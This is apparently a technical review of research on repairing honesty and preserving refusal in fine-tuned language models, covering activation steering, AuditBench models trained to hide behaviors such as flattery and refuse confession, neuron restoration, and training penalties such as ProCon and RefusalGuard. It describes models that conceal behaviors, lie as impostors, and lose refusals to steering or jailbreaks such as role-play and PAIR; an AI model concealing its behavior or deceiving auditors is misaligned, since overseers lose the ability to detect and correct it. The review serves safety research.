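
The other two rows of the table are less encouraging. Steering removed 41% to 49% of the misaligned answers and recovered only about 29% of the lost alignment score. This is not very surprising, because a model can give reckless advice without lying. Methods that prevent emergent misalignment during training target the bad answers themselves, whereas honesty steering affects them only indirectly.

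### Models trained to hide a behavior

The second test on fine-tuned models concerns concealment. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or subtly favoring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned the behavior from example conversations and half from synthetic documents that describe it. Further training taught them not to confess. A language model acting as an investigator questions each model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run succeeds if another model judges any of the ten to be right.

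Herbster and colleagues gave the investigator their steering as a tool, again using the direction from the original Llama. With it, the investigator found the hidden behavior in 83% to 91% of runs on the models trained on documents, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. AuditBench's own honesty steering had reached only 35% to 39% on the same models.

In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues across all the AuditBench models, honesty steering with that earlier tool lowered the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to misbehavior they did not have, so the investigator wasted time on false leads. The newer tool uses different training examples, a different layer (26 instead of 40) and selective rules, so it's hard to say which change explains the different result.

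The models trained on documents are also the easier half. Sheshadri and colleagues had already reached 82.6% to 86.6% on them with a tool that needs no access to activations. In this tool, a second language model writes many varied openings, and the audited model continues each one as raw text. Steering did about as well. None of the AuditBench tools beat ordinary questioning by more than 2.1 points on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Nobody has reported how the newer steering performs on those models.

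A high discovery rate also doesn't show that the model's confessions are accurate, because an investigator with ten guesses can follow up a few false confessions and still succeed. Steering helps an auditor detect the hidden behavior but doesn't remove it.

A more general weakness of tests on models made dishonest on purpose is that the models' false statements may not be lies. Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that such models often do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. This is less of a worry for AuditBench. Many of its models readily confessed before they learned not to, which suggests that they could describe their own behavior.

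### The cost to ordinary answers

Herbster and colleagues measured the side effects of steering on the original Llama. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares the steered model's answers to everyday requests with those of the unsteered model, so a win rate of 0.50 means steering did no harm. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Steering toward honesty | Win rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
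| None | 0.50 | 82.2% |
| Uniform | about 0.09 | about 69% |
| Target | about 0.09 | 65.8% |
| Reflection | about 0.42 | 78.9% |

Target steering was designed to leave good tokens unchanged, but it did as much damage as uniform steering because of where the boundary lies. The classifier was trained to separate frank accounts of a mistake from evasive ones, and its training data included no ordinary text, which is neither. On Llama, the activations for ordinary answers lie near the boundary or below it. Target steering treats those below it as dishonest and moves them all the way to the distant target. Reflection moves them only slightly, like the token at 1.5 in the example.

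On Qwen3.6 27B, target steering lowered the MMLU score by at most 0.6 points, which supports this explanation. A developer could probably avoid the problem by including ordinary text when setting the boundary, though the team has not tested this.

Target steering gave the finance model its highest honesty score on MASK, 79.4%, but the same setting ruined most of the original model's everyday answers. Reflection reached 74.6% with much less damage, so it is the better choice on Llama. Neither method noticeably slows the model down.

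The damage also makes another result harder to interpret. In a version of the game Among Us, impostors win by lying to their crewmates. When Herbster and colleagues steered the two impostors toward honesty, the crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with target steering and to 80% with reflection. They attribute the change to honesty because, they say, their methods do not reduce ability. But target steering does reduce Llama's ability, so some of the rise to 95% may have come from impostors playing badly. The 80% with reflection is therefore better evidence that honesty made the difference.

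### Earlier doubts about steering

These results go against two earlier evaluations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of controlling what Gemma 2 models write, and found that prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning and then steering methods. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*, Anthropic researchers then tested honesty methods on 32 deliberately dishonest models and found that steering improved honesty only weakly, while fine-tuning did better.

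Herbster and colleagues report that steering cut dishonesty on MASK by 60%, compared with 15% in Anthropic's evaluation, and they blame the weaker result on poor training examples and poorly chosen layers. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later tested a different kind of steering, which uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into simpler features. This kind had done badly on AxBench, but it came close to the benchmark's LoRA score when they selected and labeled the features with a supervised method. So at least some of the earlier failures came from choosing the wrong direction.

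The new results still leave open the objection that prompting is simpler, because the team did not report what happens when someone just asks the misaligned finance model to be honest. In the team's own scenarios, the truthful prompt scored 93 and the best steering scored 77, although the steered model had been told to deflect.

The team is about 90% confident that the two selective rules work very well for audits before release, and 80% confident that acting only on some tokens substantially reduces the loss of ability. Their confidence drops to 60% that directions from the original model survive realistic fine-tuning, because the changes in both of their tests may have been small compared with a full round of post-training. They are 50% confident that the same direction covers other forms of misalignment, and only 40% confident that steering can stay on permanently without tuning for each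 model. The 60% estimate matters most for repair, and it rests on two kinds of fine-tuning applied to one model.

### Restoring the ability to admit ignorance

Shi and colleagues argue that a model that bluffs after fine-tuning still recognizes the questions it cannot answer but no longer says so. Part of their evidence is that honesty rebounded quickly, after 60 steps of training on honest answers. The rest comes from probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. On FalseQA, which mixes answerable questions with questions built on false premises, a probe could tell the two kinds apart at every layer of the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on the original model also worked on the fine-tuned one without retraining, so the signal had stayed in much the same place.

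A probe can succeed by detecting anything that separates the two sets of questions, including odd wording, whether or not the model uses it. The signal may also be missing for more ordinary errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes errors in which the model recalls little about the subject from errors based on real associations with it. A Llama model trained to decline questions that led to the first kind of error also declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that led to the second. A question about something that doesn't exist probably resembles the first kind, so the evidence that fine-tuned models "know they don't know" may hold mainly for the easy cases.

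The repair, Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration (HCNR), works on weights. It needs the original model, 128 examples that teach honest answers and 128 examples from the task:

1. Score how much each neuron matters for honesty and for the task. The score is the average squared gradient, which is large if small changes to the neuron's weights would change the loss a lot.
2. Rank the neurons in each weight matrix by priority = s_honesty × log(s_honesty / s_task), and keep the top half. A neuron with scores of 4 for honesty and 1 for the task has a priority of about 5.5. If both scores are 4, the priority is 0.
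3. Among the matrices, choose the 40% in which fine-tuning changed these neurons most, relative to their original size.
4. Return the chosen neurons, about 20% of the total, to their original values.
5. Adjust the restored weights to compensate for the neurons that keep their fine-tuned values.

The last step is necessary because a mix of original and fine-tuned weights doesn't reproduce the original outputs. For example, suppose an output is the weighted sum of two inputs, each with an original weight of 1, and fine-tuning raised the second weight to 1.5. If both inputs are about 1 on honesty questions, restoring only the first weight gives an output of about 2.5 instead of the original 2. Lowering the first weight to 0.5 brings the output back to about 2. HCNR calculates such adjustments from the curvature of the squared difference between the repaired and original outputs on the honesty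 examples.

HCNR therefore restores weights and never edits activations while the model runs. But its compensation step uses the original model's internal outputs as the target, so the method is partly similar to anchoring.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on five sets of unanswerable and answerable questions. The refusal gap is how much more often the model declines the unanswerable ones. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines with the share of its refusals that are correct. The table gives averages for the model fine-tuned on HotpotQA:

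| Version | F1 | Refusal gap | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 52.0% | 31.1 points | 30.7% |
| Retrained to say "I don't know" | 70.6% | 33.4 points | 27.1% |
| Random neurons, no compensation | 54.2% | 23.0 points | 29.7% |
| Chosen neurons, no compensation | 66.0% | 33.1 points | 30.4% |
| Random neurons, with compensation | 65.4% | 36.3 points | 29.6% |
| Full HCNR | 72.8% | 42.6 points | 30.3% |

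HCNR gave the best honesty scores and lowered task accuracy by less than half a point. It took about four minutes, compared with nearly nine for the retraining.

The refusal gap is the more informative measure, because a model can get a good F1 by declining everything. If half the questions are unanswerable, such a model catches all of them and half of its refusals are correct, which gives

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 67%

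On FalseQA, HCNR raised F1 from 56.5% to 68.3%, but the refusal gap shrank from 23.3 to 17.6 points. The repaired model declined more questions but was worse at choosing which ones to decline. On questions about non-existent concepts, the gap improved from 13.8 to 35.8 points.

The table also suggests that the choice of neurons matters less than the method's name implies. Compensation, the step that matches the original model's internal outputs, appears at least as important. Restoring the chosen neurons without compensation widened the refusal gap by only 2 points, while restoring random neurons with compensation widened it by 5. In a second model, fine-tuned on medical exam questions, neuron selection and compensation contributed about equally.

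In that medical model, the average gap grew from 34.6 to 46.2 points and task accuracy stayed at 10.3%. Accuracy this low could not have fallen much further, so the lack of change is weak evidence that the repair is harmless. The HotpotQA result is more useful for judging this.

Shi and colleagues report that their method, HCNR, recovers 33.25% of the lost honesty, but their main comparison has no scores for the original model. Without those scores, we can't tell whether HCNR restores the original model's tendency to admit ignorance or adds a new tendency to decline. The tests also measure only bluffing, not lying or concealment.

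### How steering for one trait disturbs refusal

A repair for honesty could also weaken refusal. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three small chat models toward one goal at a time and measured the effect on their other behavior. Steering Llama 3.1 8B to reduce hallucinations that contradict a text it has just read left it partly jailbroken, more biased and worse at moral judgments. This happened even with conditional steering, which acts only on some prompts.

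Training a model to be more truthful may weaken refusal because the two behaviors depend on some of the same parts of the model. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) found that some attention heads (the separate units within an attention step) involved in hallucination also take part in refusal. Training a model with LoRA to be more truthful reduced the activity of the refusal heads, and the model then complied with more harmful requests.

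A simpler explanation is geometric. If the steering vector v has a component along the refusal direction r̂, adding αv changes the refusal coordinate by α(r̂ · v). Even a slight overlap matters when the push is strong. For example, at a cosine of −0.1, a push of 16 units lowers the refusal coordinate by 1.6. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) audited six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and found that the loss of safety correlated with the overlap. In one case, steering toward "self-awareness" produced an attack success rate of 42%, and adding simple jailbreaks raised it to 80%.

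The obvious correction is to remove the refusal component from the steering vector v before applying it. This should hardly affect the intended trait when v overlaps only slightly with the refusal direction. The correction consistently reduced the harm in the same audit, but *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) notes that it does not fully restore safety. The paper instead uses optimization to learn which direction to remove, so that the remaining vector preserves both refusal and the steering effect.

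Adding a random vector to the activations of Llama, Qwen and Falcon models raised their compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model. A random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so overlap with a single refusal direction can't fully explain why refusal weakens. Adding a large vector may also disrupt refusal by moving activations to places where later layers respond unpredictably.

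Herbster and colleagues leave refusal for future work, so it is unknown whether their steered finance model still refuses dangerous requests. Steering only activations below the boundary would protect refusal if harmful requests fell on the honest side. But in Llama, much ordinary text falls on the other side, so we can't assume that harmful requests don't.

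## Experiments that hold the refusal signal in place during fine-tuning

People fine-tuning a model can preserve its refusals during training, instead of repairing them afterward, by adding a penalty to the training loss that holds the refusal signal near its original strength. ProCon, RefusalGuard and the newer Safety-Direction Penalty all do this while leaving activations free to move in other directions. Extra safety examples or frozen weights can also protect refusals, so each result depends on what else changed along with the penalty.

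### How ProCon works

Du and colleagues start by computing a refusal direction r̂ at every layer of the original model. The rest of the method has three steps:

1. Run the original model on each training example. For every token of the answer, at every layer, record the refusal coordinate z₀.
2. During training, compute the same coordinate z in the current model.
3. Add up the absolute differences over all layers and answer tokens, and add the total to the task loss with weight α.

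total loss = task loss + α × Σ |z − z₀|

The penalty uses the absolute difference, not its square, so it pulls equally hard on small and large changes. If a coordinate could move independently, it would stay exactly at z₀ unless moving it lowered the task loss by more than α per unit. A coordinate that could lower the loss by 0.15 per unit would move at α = 0.1 but not at α = 0.2. Real coordinates can't move independently because they depend on shared weights, but the example shows why results are sensitive to α.

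Du and colleagues tried two penalty schedules. The steady penalty keeps α at 0.1 or 0.2 for all ten epochs. The early penalty sets α to 1 or 2 for the first few epochs, which are followed by ten ordinary epochs without the penalty. They chose the early penalty because the refusal direction turns fastest at the start of training. The Llama models needed about four penalized epochs and Qwen2 about sixteen. Adding 1,000 safety examples to the data halved the number of penalized epochs needed.

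### ProCon on benign data

The main experiments used 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 ordinary dialogues. The table gives attack success, averaged over two sets of plain requests and four kinds of jailbreak, with accuracy on 500 new reasoning problems in parentheses:

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 6.1% (41.6%) | 5.7% (73.6%) | 18.9% (63.4%) |
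| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% (66.0%) | 71.3% (76.6%) | 69.1% (75.0%) |
| Steady penalty | 28.8% (66.2%) | 62.7% (76.4%) | 36.3% (74.8%) |
| Early penalty | 20.5% (66.4%) | 37.9% (77.0%) | 33.5% (75.6%) |
| Safety examples only | 35.3% (66.8%) | not tested | not tested |
| Steady penalty and safety examples | 17.0% (66.8%) | 12.5% (76.8%) | 21.2% (75.8%) |
| Early penalty and safety examples | 12.9% (67.0%) | 9.2% (76.2%) | 17.6% (76.0%) |

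On Llama 2, the early penalty alone prevented about three quarters of the rise in attack success and kept the full reasoning gain. On Llama 3, it prevented about half of the rise, while the steady penalty prevented only 13%. Accuracy stayed within about a point of ordinary fine-tuning in every run.

The loss in task performance stays small only if the penalty is light or is removed partway through training. When Du and colleagues kept α at 1 or 2 throughout, attack success fell further, but the model also improved less on the task. Applying the penalty only early in training avoids this because the model can still learn the task in the ten ordinary epochs that follow.

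Refusals surprisingly survive those ten epochs, even though nothing holds the refusal coordinate in place. Keeping a very light penalty after the early phase changed attack success by only about 3 points in either direction, so most of the protection seems to come from the first epochs. Du and colleagues think the penalty protects the model while weight updates are large, but any method that keeps early updates small might help. A run with a low learning rate in the first epochs would distinguish the two explanations, but the study did not include one. Du and colleagues did extend ordinary fine-tuning to the same total length, and report that this weakened safety further without improving accuracy.

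A separate experiment with the steady penalty compared anchoring all layers with anchoring only the last. On Llama 2, attack success was 28.8% with all layers anchored and 48.3% with only the last. The other two models showed smaller differences in the same direction. Du and colleagues conclude that refusal builds up gradually through the network. But the penalty is a sum over layers, so restricting it to one layer also makes it much weaker unless α rises to compensate. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of which layers are anchored from the effect of the penalty's strength.

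### What the safety examples contribute

The lowest attack success rates came from combining the penalty with safety examples, which protect refusals even without a penalty. Only the Llama 2 experiments include a run with the examples alone. Du and colleagues repeated that control on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on the main data with 100 harmful examples added:

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Main data | GSM8K | Main data with harmful examples |
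|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 51.4% | 67.1% |
| Safety examples only | 35.3% | 40.6% | 46.4% |
| Early penalty only | 20.5% | not tested | 39.8% |
| Early penalty and safety examples | 12.9% | 9.5% | 15.2% |

Adding the early penalty to the safety examples lowered attack success by another 22 to 31 points, so on this model the penalty clearly has an effect of its own. (In discussing the harmful data, the paper's text credits the early penalty alone with an improvement of 11 points, the same as for the steady penalty. Its table shows 27.)

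The examples mostly restore refusals of requests that resemble them, whereas the penalty also protects against disguised requests. On the main data, the examples alone cut attack success on plain AdvBench requests from 31% to 5%, but only from 82% to 69% on SAP30, a jailbreak that wraps the request in a role-play. The early penalty alone cut the SAP30 figure to 7%, and combining it with the examples cut it to zero. The combined method still failed on 48% of requests rewritten by PAIR, an automated attack, compared with 32% for the original model.

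The benefit of adding the examples to the early penalty depends on the measure. Attack success here is the share of answers that lack a stock refusal phrase, and the examples lowered it from 20.5% to 12.9% on Llama 2. GPT-4o also rated the harm in each answer from 1 to 5, and Llama 2's average rose slightly with the examples, from 1.39 to 1.44. The examples may mainly have taught Llama 2 to phrase its refusals in the expected way. On the other two models, they lowered the harm score, from 2.36 to 1.36 on Llama 3 and from 2.16 to 1.74 on Qwen2.

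Llama 3 and Qwen2 have no control, so the closest comparison is SWAT, an earlier defense that shifts more of the early learning onto the parts of the network where changes do less harm to safety. With the same safety examples, SWAT reached 11.0% on Llama 3 and 20.9% on Qwen2. ProCon's advantage is only 2 to 3 points, which could be chance. Such similar results from two quite different methods suggest that the examples account for much of the benefit on these models. On Llama 2, SWAT with the examples reached only 24.8%, so ProCon's lead there is real.

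### How RefusalGuard works

Asif and Amiri build on ReFT, which leaves the weights frozen and edits activations at chosen layers and tokens:

h̃ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R and W are thin matrices. Rh reads a few numbers from the activation h, Wh + b supplies new values for them, and Rᵀ turns the difference into an edit of the full activation. Ordinary ReFT trains R, W and b on the task loss alone. RefusalGuard adds a penalty on the part of the edit that lies in the refusal subspace, the span of the refusal cone:

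total loss = task loss + λ × ‖P(h̃ − h)‖²

P projects onto the refusal subspace, and the method averages the penalty over the edited tokens and adds it up over layers.

Here h is the activation just before the edit, not the original model's activation on the same text. With edits at several layers, h at a later layer already includes the effects of the earlier edits. An early edit perpendicular to the refusal subspace incurs no penalty, even if it makes later layers produce a weaker refusal signal. ProCon penalizes this weakening because it compares every layer's activations with the original model's.

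*Safe Downstream Adaptation of LLMs via Refusal-Orthogonal Gated Editing* proposes a stricter version called SAGE, which also trains edits to activations but confines them to directions perpendicular to the refusal subspace. This is like making λ infinitely large and removes the need to tune it, but an edit could still weaken refusal indirectly through later layers.

### RefusalGuard after ten harmful examples

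The main test measures attack success and general ability after a model is fine-tuned on ten harmful examples. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Circuit Breaker and RepBend are rival methods that reshape the activations of harmful prompts.

| Method | Attack success, AdvBench | Answers with top harm rating, AdvBench | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 70.5% | 67% | 76.0% |
| Circuit Breaker | 23.0% | 34% | 73.0% |
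| RepBend | 12.0% | 28% | 70.5% |
| RefusalGuard | 0.85% | 21% | 67.0% |

Attack success also stayed at 2% or lower on two other sets of harmful requests, and four more models from the Gemma and Qwen families gave similar results. But with RefusalGuard, 21% of answers received the top harm rating, even though under 1% counted as successful attacks.

Both figures can be correct because they come from different measures. The attack success and refusal rates in these results add up to 100%, so an attack fails whenever the answer counts as a refusal, but harm is rated separately. At least 20% of the answers must therefore have counted as refusals and still received the top harm rating. This could happen if an answer opens by declining and then gives the dangerous information, or if the rater judges the subject of the request instead of the answer. Asif and Amiri don't explain the gap.

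The average harm score was 1.85 on a scale that goes up to 5. If 21% of the answers scored 5, the others must have averaged about 1.01, so the rater found almost every answer either harmless or extremely harmful. Judged by these ratings, RefusalGuard reduced severely harmful answers from 67% to 21%, which is still a large improvement but much smaller than the fall in attack success.

RefusalGuard's GSM8K accuracy was 9 to 10 points lower than LoRA's in all five models. Asif and Amiri attribute the loss to the restriction on updates along refusal directions. This explanation is doubtful, because ten harmful examples contain no math for the restriction to block. The edits may instead have disrupted abilities the original models already had, but this can't be tested without GSM8K scores for those models. The reported scores also call for some caution, because exact match is higher than accuracy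 for every method on GSM8K, even though it is supposed to be the stricter measure.

### RefusalGuard on benign data

An appendix reports fine-tuning on three harmless datasets: GSM8K, MedQA (medical exam questions), and OpenOrca (general instructions). Each model's task accuracy is measured on the dataset it was fine-tuned on.

| Model and training data | Attack success, LoRA | Attack success, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
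|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 42.0% | 5.0% | 78.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 36.0% | 3.5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MedQA | 35.0% | 4.0% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenOrca | 37.0% | 4.8% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

RefusalGuard lowers task accuracy by 1.7 to 3.7 points in these runs. Without the original models' scores, we can't tell how much of the gain from fine-tuning is lost. If Llama 3.1 had scored 78% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, a loss of 1.7 points would be more than half of LoRA's gain. Here too, the harm ratings improved less than attack success. On AdvBench, after GSM8K training, 42% of Llama's answers received the top harm rating with LoRA and 24% with RefusalGuard.

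All of these tables compare RefusalGuard with LoRA, which changes the weights. A fairer control would be ReFT without the penalty, and one experiment on Llama 3.1 8B includes it:

| λ | Attack success | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 41% | 78.1% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 77.9% |
| 0.05 | 17% | 77.6% |
| 0.10 | 12% | 77.2% |
| 0.20 | 9% | 76.4% |
| 0.50 | 7% | 74.9% |

Attack success falls steadily as the penalty grows, which is good evidence that the penalty has an effect. At λ = 0.10, the penalty lowers attack success by 29 points and task score by less than 1 point. At λ = 0.50, attack success matches the original model's 7%, but the loss in task score rises to 3.2 points.

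The penalty's contribution to the main results is harder to determine because, as with the drift measurements, it is unclear which training data this experiment used. If it used the ten harmful examples, replacing LoRA with unpenalized ReFT cut attack success from about 70% to 41%, so freezing the weights explains a large part of the improvement. If it used benign data, LoRA's attack success was 33% to 40%, so freezing the weights explains none of the improvement. Neither possibility explains why attack success is 7% with the strongest penalty in this experiment but 2% or less in the main results after ten harmful examples. A method that only preserves refusal should not reduce attack success well below the original model's, so either the tests differ or training also made the model more cautious.

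### A penalty for reasoning fine-tuning

Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often teach this by fine-tuning on worked solutions. This training can make a model refuse less often. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B and 7B with LoRA on 10,000 math, code and general reasoning examples, none of them harmful.

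They contrast answers to find their direction, rather than prompts as ProCon does for its refusal direction. They pair each of 520 harmful requests with a refusal and a compliant reply, run both through the original model, and take the difference between the two sets' average activations at the last token. Every refusal consists of the same two sentences, so the team acknowledges that the resulting safety direction ŝ may partly represent the wording of those sentences.

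The next step is to choose layers. Zhu and colleagues run ordinary fine-tuning once and look for layers whose activations changed more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. This picks out layers 15 to 19 of 28 in the 7B model and layers 20 to 26 of 36 in the 3B model. They then train again from the original model with an added term:

penalty = γ × average over chosen layers of (ŝ · (h − h₀))²

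The weight γ is 0.5, and h₀ comes from running the same reasoning example with LoRA switched off. The training loss includes no safety examples. The method relies on the small weight changes affecting every prompt similarly, so that limiting movement along ŝ on math problems also limits it on harmful requests.

The table compares the original models with the same models after ordinary fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with the penalty. The harmful answers are responses to 300 HEx-PHI requests. SafetyBench tests safety knowledge with multiple-choice questions, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

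| Model | Harmful answers | SafetyBench | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, original | 10.0% | 69.1% | 29.7% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| 3B, ordinary fine-tuning | 20.3% | 57.9% | 28.6% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| 3B, with the penalty | 10.0% | 69.6% | 25.9% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| 7B, original | 13.3% | 79.5% | 33.3% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 25.3% | 76.5% | 35.7% | 10.8% | 7.5% |
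| 7B, with the penalty | 11.3% | 79.4% | 31.3% | 15.0% | 9.6% |

Harmful answers returned to about their original rate in both models. Ordinary fine-tuning had barely improved the reasoning scores, so the experiment can't show that the penalty preserves what the fine-tuning taught. With the penalty, GPQA accuracy was 3.8 and 2.0 points lower than in the original models, although the standard error of each score is about 2 points.

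#### What the models do instead of complying

The penalty reduced harmful answers from the 7B model almost entirely by making it write thinking traces less often. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model wrote a trace on 60% of the harmful requests, and 39% of those answers were harmful, compared with 4% of answers without a trace. With the penalty, it wrote a trace on only 18% of the requests, but 42% of those answers were still harmful. The original model never writes these traces, so on harmful requests the penalty undid much of the style learned in fine-tuning. The study doesn't report how often the 7B model still writes a trace on math problems, though the model's AIME scores did not suffer.

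The 3B model, by contrast, wrote a thinking trace on every harmful request. Of its 270 answers that counted as refusals, 181 were repetitive loops that eventually refused or ran out of space, and 56 of those loops contained some harmful material. Only one was a short refusal. The evaluation removes the trace before the judge scores the answer, so harmful text inside a trace doesn't count. The 3B model may match the original's 10% rate of harmful answers, but it doesn't refuse the way the original does.

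#### Choosing layers and strength

The 3B result also needed a second choice of layers, because penalizing layers 20 to 26 left harmful answers at 18.7%. Movement along ŝ nearly disappeared in those layers but continued in later ones, which Zhu and colleagues call compensation. They extended the penalty to layers 19 to 32, which lowered the rate to 10.0%. Lu and colleagues warn that harmful fine-tuning can get around internal constraints in a similar way.

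When the team extended its penalty on the 7B model from layers 15–19 to layers 15–23, harmful answers rose from 11.3% to 19.3%. The team attributes this to more movement in layer 24, the first layer without a penalty. That explains at most part of the rise, because layer 24 still moved less than a third as much as it did under ordinary fine-tuning, while harmful answers rose more than halfway back to the unprotected rate.

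The results for different strengths are more worrying. On the 3B model, with the final choice of layers, harmful answers varied as follows:

| γ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 20.3% | 7.7% | 10.3% | 18.0% | 10.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |

The weakest penalty gave the fewest harmful answers, and one ten times as strong hardly helped. If the penalty worked as intended, a stronger one should protect at least as well until it began to damage the model. Rejudging the same answers changed the rate by at most 1.3 points, so variation in judging doesn't explain the pattern. Each setting had only one training run, though, and variation between runs could account for much of it. Zhu and colleagues also used the same 300 HEx-PHI requests to choose the layers and to measure the final result, which favors settings that happened to do well on them.

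Reasoning training also doesn't always cause the loss of safety that the penalty addresses. Harmful answers became less common in Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B and Qwen2.5 14B after the same kind of training. The team tested the penalty only on the two models that had become less safe while keeping their reasoning scores. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) also reports mixed results from trying both a training penalty and later weight merging to protect reasoning models.

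### Prompts, layers and controls compared

| | ProCon | RefusalGuard | Safety-Direction Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference for the penalty | original model on the same text | activation just before each edit | original model on the same text |
| Text | all answer tokens in the training data, with or without safety examples | edited tokens in the training data | last token of each reasoning example |
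| Layers | all | those with edits | 5 of 28, or 14 of 36 |
| Same training without the penalty | all three models | one experiment on one model | both models |
| Rival defenses | six on Llama 2, one on the others | two | none |
| Test of false refusals | none | none | none |

ProCon has the best controls of the three, and its Llama 2 results are the strongest evidence that holding the refusal coordinate in place protects refusals during benign fine-tuning. RefusalGuard shows the clearest relationship between penalty strength and effect, but the results of that experiment don't match its main results. The Safety-Direction Penalty has a clean control in each model, but its results vary erratically with γ, so the comparison is hard to trust without repeated runs.

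All three penalties measure distance from a reference, so they resist movement toward refusal as much as movement away from it. Some related methods also aim to strengthen the safety signal. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned guard models, which screen text for other AI systems, with a method that anchors and sharpens the safety directions. One of them, WildGuard, ended with an attack success rate of 3.6%, lower than before fine-tuning.

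In principle, a penalty that resists movement in both directions should cause few false refusals. But ProCon's best results also depend on 1,000 safety examples, and safety examples can make a model refuse too much. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Mistral model was trained on half as many during replay and refused most harmless requests that look dangerous. Accuracy on reasoning problems wouldn't reveal such a change, because almost none of those problems look dangerous.

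## Trials of when staying close to the original model blocks wanted learning

In the benign experiments, preserving refusal lowered reasoning accuracy by only about a point with ProCon and task accuracy by 2 to 4 points with RefusalGuard. But those tasks mostly involved improving at something the model already did. An anchor should reduce task performance more when the task requires the model to behave differently. Kaczér and colleagues tested this by applying several defenses to the same models and measuring how much emergent misalignment each defense prevented and how much of the intended task the model still learned.

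### The defenses

Most of the experiments fine-tune Qwen2.5 7B with LoRA on one of four datasets: insecure code, or subtly bad legal, medical or security advice. Each run uses 5,400 examples. The defenses work as follows:

- The KL penalty anchors the model's outputs on the training examples, with a weight of λ = 0.1 in the main runs.
- LDIFS applies the full-state penalty to the same examples, with λ = 1 in the main runs.
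- Preventive steering adds a multiple of an "evil" vector to the activations at one layer during training and stops adding it afterward. The vector is the difference in mean activations between answers written under an evil system prompt and answers written under a helpful one.
- Inoculation prompting puts "You are an evil, malicious assistant" in the system prompt during training and leaves it out afterward.
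- Mixed-in data adds ordinary questions with good answers, equal to 5% of the training set in the main runs.

Pushing a model toward evil during training is meant to keep it well behaved afterward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that with the added vector, the model doesn't need to shift in that direction to fit the data. If the bad answers call for a shift of 5 units and steering already supplies 5, the weights don't need to learn any of that shift. The shift disappears when the steering stops. Inoculation prompting relies on the same idea, with the evil prompt supplying the shift.

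The mixed-in data come from WildGuardMix, a public collection of instructions and answers. Kaczér and colleagues either choose examples at random or rank them by a score:

score = (average loss of misaligned models − loss of the original model) / (loss of the original model + a small constant)

A high score means that the original model is likely to give the answer but misaligned models are not. None of the misaligned models used for scoring was trained on the dataset being tested. Many of the top-ranked answers were refusals, and the team removed the refusals because they made the fine-tuned models less coherent.

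In another variant, the original model writes the answers to randomly chosen WildGuardMix questions. This is close to anchoring outputs, but it uses text from outside the task.

### LDIFS in image models

Mukhoti and colleagues tested LDIFS mainly on CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. To measure how much CLIP forgot, they froze the fine-tuned image network, trained a linear classifier on its activations for a different task, and compared the classifier's accuracy with that of one trained on the original network's activations.

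Ordinary fine-tuning on photographs of house numbers lowered average accuracy on eight other tasks by 8.7 points. With LDIFS the drop was 0.3 points, and accuracy on house numbers was 97.0%, compared with 97.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. In eight of ten such experiments, LDIFS left the model slightly better at the other tasks than it was before fine-tuning.

This was easier than preserving a chat model's behavior for two reasons. First, each test trained a new classifier, which measures only whether the information is still there, so activations could move as long as the classes remained separable. A chat model fine-tuned with LoRA here keeps its old output matrix, so a modest shift can change its answer. Second, learning house numbers doesn't conflict with anything CLIP did before.

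### Which defenses prevented misalignment

Kaczér and colleagues asked each model eight open-ended questions, in three formats each, that had nothing to do with the training data. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from Qwen2.5 7B, which was 0.08% before fine-tuning:

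| Defense | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.01 | 25.29 | 19.75 | 26.25 |
| LDIFS | 3.64 | 26.75 | 20.21 | 24.42 |
| KL penalty | 0.38 | 2.21 | 1.58 | 2.04 |
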